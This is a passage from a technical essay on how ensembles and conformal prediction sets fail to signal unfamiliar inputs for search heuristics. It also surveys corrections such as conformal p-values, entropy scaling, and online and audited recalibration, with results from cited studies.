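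A larger puzzle can have the opposite effect. Suppose the input has room for a 5×5 board but all the training puzzles are 4×4, so the entries for the extra cells are always zero. The training data then don't constrain the weights on those entries, and in an exact posterior these weights keep their prior spread. On a 5×5 puzzle these weights affect the predictions, so the samples disagree. The disagreement is a sign that the puzzle is unfamiliar, but the unconstrained weights also make the predictions less accurate. Ordinary training often includes a penalty that pushes unused weights toward zero. Every ensemble member would then ignore the extra cells, and their estimates might agree closely despite using only part of the puzzle.

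A larger board is a case of the covariate shift described earlier. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, proposed priors meant to help Bayesian networks generalize under such shifts. D'Angelo and Henning's argument implies that a prior that succeeds may also make the network's uncertainty less likely to rise under them. Many guides have no unused inputs because they apply the same weights to every tile or symbol, so a longer formula made of familiar symbols may cause no disagreement even if the guide can't handle it.

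The direct tests on search problems described earlier gave mixed results. Epistemic variance helped Marom and Rosman choose training puzzles, and the dropout variance of process reward models rose on solutions in an unfamiliar style, but learned uncertainties did not help the search in new mazes.

*Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) tested ways to detect unfamiliar inputs to language models that solve mathematics problems. The accuracy of detectors that used the models' outputs varied greatly across pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data sets. Using worked solutions instead of final answers did not help. The paper's own method, which tracks how the internal representation of a problem changes from layer to layer, did much better than the traditional detectors. The method is not Bayesian, but its success suggests that some signs of unfamiliarity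 do not appear in the output, where ensembles usually measure disagreement.

Unlike an image classifier, a search evaluates many states from the same problem, so their scores can be averaged to detect unfamiliar problems more reliably. If familiar and unfamiliar states have Gaussian scores with equal variances and an AUROC of 0.72, averaging 25 independent scores would raise the AUROC above 0.99. The real gain would be smaller because states in one search tree share much of their error. An engineer could measure the gain by training on small puzzles and checking how well the average variance over a whole search separates small puzzles from larger ones.

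## Whether conformal methods warn of unfamiliar inputs

A conformal guarantee applies to inputs that are exchangeable with the calibration set. On unfamiliar inputs, the true answer may be missing from the prediction set far more often than intended. In many experiments, coverage fell sharply on such inputs while the sets stayed the same size or shrank, so a search could not have relied on larger sets as a sign to be cautious.

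### Why a prediction set can stay small

Suppose a network ranks tactics for a theorem prover, and calibration on familiar proof states gives a threshold of 10%, so the prediction set contains every tactic with a probability above 10%. If the network gives one tactic 97% on an unfamiliar state, the set contains only that tactic, as it would for a familiar state. The set can include more tactics only if the network spreads its probability over several of them, and even then at most nine can exceed 10%. If the network spreads its probability evenly over 20 tactics, each gets 5% and the set is empty.

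A common alternative, called adaptive prediction sets, adds tactics from most to least likely until their combined probability reaches a calibrated level. If that level is 0.95, the 97% state still gets one tactic, but the evenly spread state gets 19. The size of the set can therefore show when the network's probabilities are spread out, but not when it gives a wrong tactic high probability. A single conformal margin for a heuristic gives no warning, because it is the same for every state.

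### Coverage and set size on shifted images

Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, calibrated six image classifiers on half of the ImageNet validation set, with a target of 90% coverage. They kept the same thresholds for seven shifted collections: newly gathered photographs, drawings and other renditions, images chosen because a standard network misclassifies them, and four kinds of corruption. They used three conformal methods, giving 126 combinations of classifier, collection and method. Coverage was below 90% in 114 of these, and the other 12 all used adaptive sets.

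The table shows coverage and average set size for the older ResNet-50 and for ViT-B, the most accurate network in the study. There are 1,000 possible labels.

| Test images | ResNet-50, fixed threshold | ResNet-50, adaptive sets | ViT-B, fixed threshold | ViT-B, adaptive sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.9%, 2.05 labels | 89.9%, 9.1 labels | 90.0%, 1.19 labels | 90.0%, 4.6 labels |
| New photographs | 80.9%, 2.46 | 86.3%, 15.8 | 80.5%, 1.22 | 87.7%, 9.1 |
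| Drawings and renditions | 50.4%, 3.37 | 71.0%, 26.6 | 58.1%, 0.95 | 83.6%, 27.5 |
| Misclassified images | 2.9%, 3.08 | 20.3%, 16.1 | 48.6%, 1.20 | 80.3%, 16.4 |

With a fixed threshold, ViT-B's prediction sets lost almost half their coverage on the misclassified images but barely changed in size. On drawings, they shrank to an average of less than one label. ResNet-50's 2.9% coverage on the misclassified images is a special case, because the collection's creators chose images that this network got wrong.

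Adaptive sets grew considerably, probably because the networks spread their probability over more labels. For ViT-B on drawings, they were six times as large as usual, which a program could detect. But the growth was not reliable. For another network, DeiT-S, the sets shrank from an average of 91 labels on the original images to 74 on the drawings, although coverage fell to 85%. Very large sets also give a search little guidance. On images with reduced contrast, ResNet-50's adaptive sets averaged 178 labels and still fell short of 90% coverage.

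A follow-up paper, *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tested several networks on 19 kinds of corruption. With a fixed threshold, set sizes hardly varied, whatever the coverage. When the corruption changed gradually during a test, coverage averaged 59% and the sets averaged 3.1 labels, so a user watching only the sizes would have seen little sign that coverage was low.

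Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, also measured how large the prediction sets should have been. They added increasing amounts of noise to CIFAR-10 images and, with a target of 80% coverage, compared the original threshold with one calibrated on labeled noisy images.

| Noise level | Coverage, original threshold | Labels per set, original threshold | Labels per set, recalibrated |
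|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.9% | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 51.5% | 0.86 | 2.34 |
| 1.5 | 30.0% | 0.83 | 5.06 |

At the highest noise level, the sets needed about five labels on average but had fewer than one. On handwritten digits, the average fell to 0.41 labels under the heaviest noise, so at least 59% of the sets were empty. A search should therefore also treat an unusually high number of empty sets as a warning. On CIFAR-10, however, the average of 0.83 labels does not imply many more empty sets than expected at 80% coverage.

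### Confident errors after the start of COVID-19

Coverage can fall sharply even as a model becomes more confident. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studies adaptive prediction sets on eight classification tasks, such as predicting the payment terms of a sales order, using supply-chain records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained boosted decision trees 50 times per task on records from before February 2020, calibrated the prediction sets on records from the following months, and tested them on records from after July 2020.

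Coverage fell by 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. For payment terms, it fell from 91% to 14%. In the three tasks with the largest drops, all above 70 points, the average entropy of the predictions also fell, so the models had become more certain. Lee reports that the prediction sets shrank in these cases. Entropy rose in four tasks with smaller drops, so a program that treated rising entropy as a warning would have missed the three largest drops.

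Standard tests for distribution shift did not distinguish the tasks that lost much coverage from those that lost little, either. All three tests that Lee tried detected a shift in all eight tasks, including the one whose coverage fell by only 0.1 points, and the strength of the signal had almost no correlation with this loss.

Lee attributes the worst models' failures to heavy reliance on one feature, such as a document number whose values were nearly all new in the test period. This explanation is probably incomplete, because document numbers would also be new in an ordinary year, and coverage fell by at most 2 points in a similar test on records from 2018 and 2019. For the boosted trees, the top feature's share of importance predicted the loss of coverage well (rank correlation 0.83). For a small neural network, the correlation was only 0.43 and not statistically significant, although coverage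 fell by up to 82 points. The top feature's share of importance is therefore not yet a dependable test for neural guides.

### Calibrating a Bayesian network

When the conformal margin is proportional to a Bayesian standard deviation, calibration multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor. This can improve or worsen coverage on unfamiliar inputs.

A Bayesian heuristic might be underconfident on familiar puzzles, reporting a standard deviation of 4 moves when its errors have a standard deviation of only 2. A 90% lower bound then needs a margin of 2.56 moves, so calibration multiplies the reported standard deviation by 0.64 instead of the usual 1.28 for a Gaussian. If the reported standard deviation rises to 6 on larger puzzles and matches that of the errors, which have a mean of 0, the uncalibrated bound would hold for 90% of those puzzles, but the calibrated bound would hold for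 only 74%. That is still better than a constant margin of 2.56 moves, which would hold for 67%.

Calibration helps if the heuristic is overconfident. Suppose it reports a standard deviation of 1 move on familiar puzzles, where the true value is 2, and 2 moves on larger puzzles, where the true value is 4. Calibration doubles the factor to 2.56, which raises coverage on the larger puzzles from 74% to 90%. This works only because the heuristic is overconfident by the same ratio on both kinds of puzzle.

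Experiments by Kasa and colleagues show both effects with ordinary networks. One of their baselines skipped calibration and added labels to each set until the network's probabilities totaled 90%. On drawings, its sets included the true label 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the calibrated sets. On microscope images of cells from new experiments, its sets included the true label 48% of the time, compared with 84% for the calibrated sets. The baseline also used a different rule for adding labels, so calibration may not account for the whole difference. Calibration could similarly reduce coverage for networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which tended to be underconfident on CIFAR-10.

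### Conformal p-values

Instead of reading a warning into the size of a set, a program can test directly whether an input is unusual. It needs a score s(x) that is higher for stranger inputs, such as the disagreement within an ensemble, and a reference set of n familiar inputs that the network did not train on. Unlike calibration examples, these don't need known answers. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the p-value

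p(x) = (1 + number of reference inputs with a score of at least s(x)) / (n + 1).

Suppose 19 of 999 reference states have an ensemble variance at least as high as the new state's. The p-value is then 20/1,000, or 0.02. A program that flags every state with a p-value of 0.05 or less would flag this one.

If the new state is exchangeable with the reference states, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however poor the score is. The proof is the same as for conformal bounds, and the guarantee again holds on average over reference sets. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, drew 53 separate reference sets of 10,000 images each to check how much the rate varies between sets. The false-alarm rates closely followed the Beta distribution predicted by theory. With 999 reference states and a threshold of 0.05,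 that distribution implies a rate between about 3.9% and 6.2% for 90% of reference sets.

The test has no corresponding guarantee of detecting unfamiliar inputs. Bates and colleagues applied one outlier detector to seven data sets, limiting false alarms to an expected 20% of all flagged points. It found 98% of the outliers in space shuttle data, 68% of fraudulent credit-card transactions, 18% of abnormal mammograms and none of the outliers in a collection of object images. On average, false alarms stayed within the limit on all seven data sets, apart from small sampling error. If a score is no higher on larger puzzles than on familiar ones, the test will flag only about 5% of the larger puzzles.

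Bates and colleagues also derive stricter p-values that stay valid for 90% of reference sets, instead of only on average. With these p-values, detection fell from 42% to 10% on a set of handwritten digits but hardly changed on the shuttle data.

In a search that evaluates 10,000 familiar states, a threshold of 0.05 produces about 500 false alarms. The smallest possible p-value with 999 reference states is 0.001, so even the strictest useful threshold produces about ten. Combining the p-values of many states with Fisher's method, a standard technique, doesn't solve this, because the method assumes the p-values are independent and they all depend on the same reference set. Bates and colleagues show that when there are three times as many tested points as reference points, the method's false-alarm rate rises from a nominal 5% to about 20%, even if the points are independent. States in one search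 tree are also dependent on each other, which makes the problem worse.

As with the guarantee for A*, the remedy is to compute one score per problem, such as the average ensemble variance over the first 100 states of its search. Comparing this score with those of 999 familiar problems searched in the same way gives a valid p-value for the whole problem. But a low p-value shows only that the problem is unusual, not that the guide is wrong about it, and Lee's eight tasks show how much the two can differ.

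### Corrections that need no new answers

Restoring coverage, not just raising an alarm, requires information about the new inputs or their answers. Reweighting, described earlier for states that a search selects, can also correct for a change in the problems themselves. Each weight is a density ratio, which measures how common an input is among the new problems relative to the calibration set. The method also requires that the relation between inputs and answers stay the same. Exact heuristics meet this condition because a puzzle state's true cost never changes. A process reward model does not meet it if a different language model starts writing the solutions.

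Reweighting warns of too little relevant data by giving no finite bound. With 99 calibration states whose weights average 1 and a miss rate of 10%, this happens when a new state's weight is above 11, because that state then has more than 10% of the total weight. The weights are hard to know. An engineer can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old problems from new ones, but this fails if the two barely overlap. In Lee's tasks, such a classifier was right more than 99.9% of the time, so almost no old records resembled the new ones.

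Robust methods avoid estimating the exact ratio by choosing a prediction set large enough for every shift in some family. If no kind of problem becomes more than five times as common, the miss rate can grow at most fivefold. Calibrating for a 2% miss rate, which takes at least 49 solved problems, therefore guarantees 90% coverage. This family excludes shifts that introduce kinds of problem absent from the calibration distribution, such as larger boards.

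Another family of methods assumes a limit on how far each input can shift. Siahkali and colleagues consider inputs that shift by at most ρ, with a score that changes by at most L per unit of distance. Each score then rises by at most Lρ, so adding Lρ to the threshold preserves coverage. This approach suits camera noise better than puzzles or proofs, where changing one symbol can make a true statement false.

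Entropy scaling uses the network's uncertainty on a batch of new inputs without any answers. Kasa and colleagues compute the entropy of each prediction and take the 90% quantile, u. In the version with higher coverage, they keep a label y if

p(y | x) · max(1, u²) ≥ t,

where t is the original threshold. If t is 0.1 and u is 2, labels with a probability of at least 0.025 enter the set.

For ResNet-50, this raised coverage from 81% to 91% on new photographs and from 50% to 72% on drawings, where the sets grew from 3.4 to 23 labels. On the most severe loss of contrast, coverage rose from 9% to 60%, and to 87% when the program also updated the network to make its predictions on the new images less uncertain. Scaling does not guarantee coverage, though. In Siahkali and colleagues' test with the heaviest noise on CIFAR-10, it raised coverage only from 30% to 39%. Scaling also cannot correct confident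 errors. In the theorem-proving example, a true tactic with a probability of 0.01 would still be missing from the set. In Lee's worst tasks, where entropy fell, the scaling factor would probably have been smaller on the new records than on the old ones.

Siahkali and colleagues instead calibrate on the network's own guesses for the new inputs. If the program treats every guess as correct, no prediction set contains more than one label, except in ties, so coverage cannot exceed the network's accuracy. Their version replaces doubtful guesses with random labels, which loosens the threshold. Coverage on CIFAR-10 stayed between 78% and 91% at all three noise levels, but on the noisiest handwritten digits it reached only 53%, below the 80% target.

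### Corrections from answers revealed later

Online methods adjust the threshold after each true answer arrives. In a simple version for scores between 0 and 1 and a target miss rate of 10%, the program raises the threshold by 0.9η after a miss and lowers it by 0.1η after a success, where η sets the step size. After T problems with M misses, the total change is η(M − 0.1T). The threshold can never move by more than 1 + η, because sets above 1 always contain the answer and sets below 0 never do. Therefore

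|M/T − 0.1| ≤ (1 + η) / (ηT).

With η = 0.05, the share of misses over 1,000 problems is between 7.9% and 12.1%, whatever order the problems come in. This bound doesn't require exchangeability, but it describes a long-run frequency, so the program could miss the answer on most of the hard problems if it missed few of the easy ones.

Online methods can recover coverage under unfamiliar inputs, but their prediction sets can become very large. In the test with gradually changing corruption, one online method reached 90% coverage with sets averaging 101 labels, and another needed 403. Entropy scaling with network updates reached 88% with an average of only 22 labels and without access to the correct answers. Online adjustment recovered between 48 and 72 points of coverage in Lee's three worst tasks, but in one of them the sets contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers. Sets that large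 are nearly useless for guiding a search, although a threshold that keeps rising is a clear but late sign that the network guiding the search no longer works.

Audited conformal prediction uses a small labeled sample from the new distribution to find where the old network fails. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), who introduced the method in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, split this sample in two. They use one half to train an audit model that predicts whether the old network's answer is right, based on the input and signals such as the network's confidence or ensemble disagreement. They calibrate on the other half. If the network gives a half-finished proof a 97% chance of success, but the audit model estimates only a 60% chance that its prediction of success is right, the program uses 60% for success and 40% for failure. With a threshold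 of 0.1, the prediction set contains both outcomes.

Coverage holds on average over the new distribution even if the audit model is poor, because the calibration examples come from that distribution. A second version groups inputs by how reliable the old network is on them and also aims for coverage within each group. Its guarantee weakens when the audit model puts inputs in the wrong group. If the unreliable group makes up 20% of inputs and the audit model misplaces 2% of all inputs, the guaranteed coverage for that group falls from 90% to 79%.

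Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tumor images, 90% from the hospital that supplied the training data and 10% from another. They used between 200 and 2,000 new labeled images. Ordinary recalibration reached 90% coverage overall but missed the correct answer much more often where the old network was unreliable. The audited versions improved coverage there with sets of similar average size. Retraining the old network on the new images produced overly large sets. But the audit model needs enough labels to learn from, and labels used to train it can't be used for calibration.

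### Which corrections suit a search

A search system can often obtain true answers later, for example by running an exact solver overnight to find a puzzle's shortest solution or by checking a proof in Lean. Online and audited methods can use these answers, but the answers that arrive first are not a random sample. Suppose a conformal bound fails on 5% of the puzzles an exact solver can finish and on 40% of the rest, and the solver finishes three quarters of them. The program measures a miss rate of 5% and reduces its margin, although the true rate is about 14%.

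Counting every unfinished puzzle as a miss, as in the calibration for A*, avoids this bias. But with a quarter of them unfinished and a target miss rate of 10%, the margin would grow until the bound was useless. Partial results can help, because when IDA* with an admissible heuristic runs out of time, its current limit is still a proven lower bound on the cost. If the guide's adjusted estimate is no higher than this limit, it is not an overestimate, and the program can count it as a success. Branch and bound gives a similar lower bound for integer programs. In theorem proving, a failed search leaves the question open unless the prover can prove the statement's negation.

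For a change that happens once, such as a move from 15-puzzles to 24-puzzles, the simplest correction is to choose new problems at random, solve them with a longer search, and repeat the ordinary calibration. Ninety-nine such problems are enough for a 90% bound, with the variation in coverage described earlier. With several hundred, the engineer could also train an audit model to identify problems on which the guide tends to fail. Online adjustment is better suited to cases where the problems keep changing and their answers arrive soon after each search. Until the first answers arrive, the program can use conformal p-values to decide which problems need a longer search. It should also run a longer search on some problems chosen at random, because the p-values may miss those on which the guide is confidently wrong.
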